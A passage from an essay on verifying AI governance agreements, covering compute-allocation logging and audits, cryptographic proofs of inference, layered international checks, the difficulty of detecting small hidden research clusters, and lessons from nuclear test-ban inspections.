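Replacing people with AI agents could make one part of monitoring easier, because inspectors can read everything an agent writes without invading a person's privacy. Scher also expects fewer legal and moral objections to watching machines. But agents are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, and their records are useful only if someone preserves them, as one Soviet biologist did with the whaling records.

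### Logs and auditors

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing work and publish how they divide it. They aim to slow the development of more capable models by limiting the share of compute that companies use for it. For each research job, the log would include its owner, its code and data, the type of chip and the time the job ran. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into categories, and an outside auditor would verify the result. The company might publish a new breakdown every two weeks.

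Dean and Larsen's example company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 19% for serving customers, and 2% for work that both serves customers and feeds back into training. The rest goes to safety filters, other research and idle chips. Compute is hard to label because the same work can honestly belong under two headings, as that 2% does. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't precisely define research on capabilities.

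Dean and Larsen would also have the company describe perhaps 30 projects it says have little effect on capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 5% of the compute in that group were mislabelled, the chance of picking at least one mislabelled project would be:

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

Somebody would still have to recognise it, which HealthSouth's auditors failed to do.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. The 6% figure is a forecast for a proposed system. If it means 6% of all the compute, the error in the 100,000-chip example would be 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. An audit with that error could still tell whether a company has cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, as in their illustration. But the error is nearly twice the European threshold, so the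 audit could miss an entire training run that the law covers.

The problems that worry them most include compute outside the company's own systems and misclassified research, which correspond to undeclared sites and relabelling in the other cases. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) similarly divides the auditors' task into checking that the compute they can see matches the claimed breakdown and checking that there is no compute they can't see. Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that passing the first check is little evidence of passing the second.

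Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements have legal consequences, such as financial reports. They expect chief executives to check the numbers more carefully if they could be personally liable for them. Such liability reportedly helped expose HealthSouth.

Cryptography could make part of the audit less dependent on the company's word. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. In the 100,000-chip example, such proofs could support the claim that chips were serving customers, but they could not show what the company did with chips for which it offered no proof.

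According to *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026), it is easier to check that chips are doing only inference than to check that permitted training stays below a limit. A rule against all training would therefore be easier to verify, but it would stop the training that a FLOP limit allows. None of the tools for these checks is ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey whose author disclaims expertise. According to the survey, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

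### Is AI harder to check than a weapons programme?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is fairly optimistic. It proposes six layers of checks: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The three layers that rely on people need little preparation, but cheaters will probably be able to evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

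Redundant checks help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss a violation 30% of the time. If they are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3^3). If they all rely on the same falsified log, they could all miss it 30% of the time. EY's documents about Wirecard's cash had a similar weakness.

Scher is less confident. He thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past covert weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips. He cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half had needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight chips like those in the earlier example could perform 10^21 FLOP in under four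 days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

These two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different activities. The six layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, while Scher is asking how to stop research whose hardware might fit in a cupboard. A rule about training runs above 10^26 FLOP is easier to check than a rule about such research. But if small, hidden experiments keep making algorithms more efficient, a model trained below that threshold could eventually be as capable as those the rule was meant to catch.

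Scher reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers eventually need more compute, which makes them easier to detect. A secret group might also want to use a large monitored data centre for the final training run. He therefore proposes that inspectors review the code used there for unfamiliar methods. This review would miss work done entirely in secret data centres. Scher considers these the hardest problem, because a group could use them to test ideas and to run AI models that do the research.

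### Three inspections or seven

Better technology may not be enough for a treaty. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear specialists Panda and McKeon (2026) point out that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. They also distinguish IAEA safeguards, which check that a country's civilian programme stays civilian, from arms control, in which rivals check each other's compliance with an agreement. They complain that people working on AI often treat the two as interchangeable. A domestic reporting law isn't much like either, since a government can compel a company in ways that the IAEA can't compel a state.

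In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. He worries most that the access that reassures one side can expose the other's secrets. Better analysis increases that risk, because a sensor that can distinguish training from inference may also reveal something about how the model works. Limiting what inspectors learn protects those secrets but leaves more doubt about compliance. Iran gives a similar reason for withholding information from the IAEA.

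In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley describes each number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and no seismologist had calculated either one. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. An AI treaty could make a similar compromise by covering large training runs and leaving out small-scale research.
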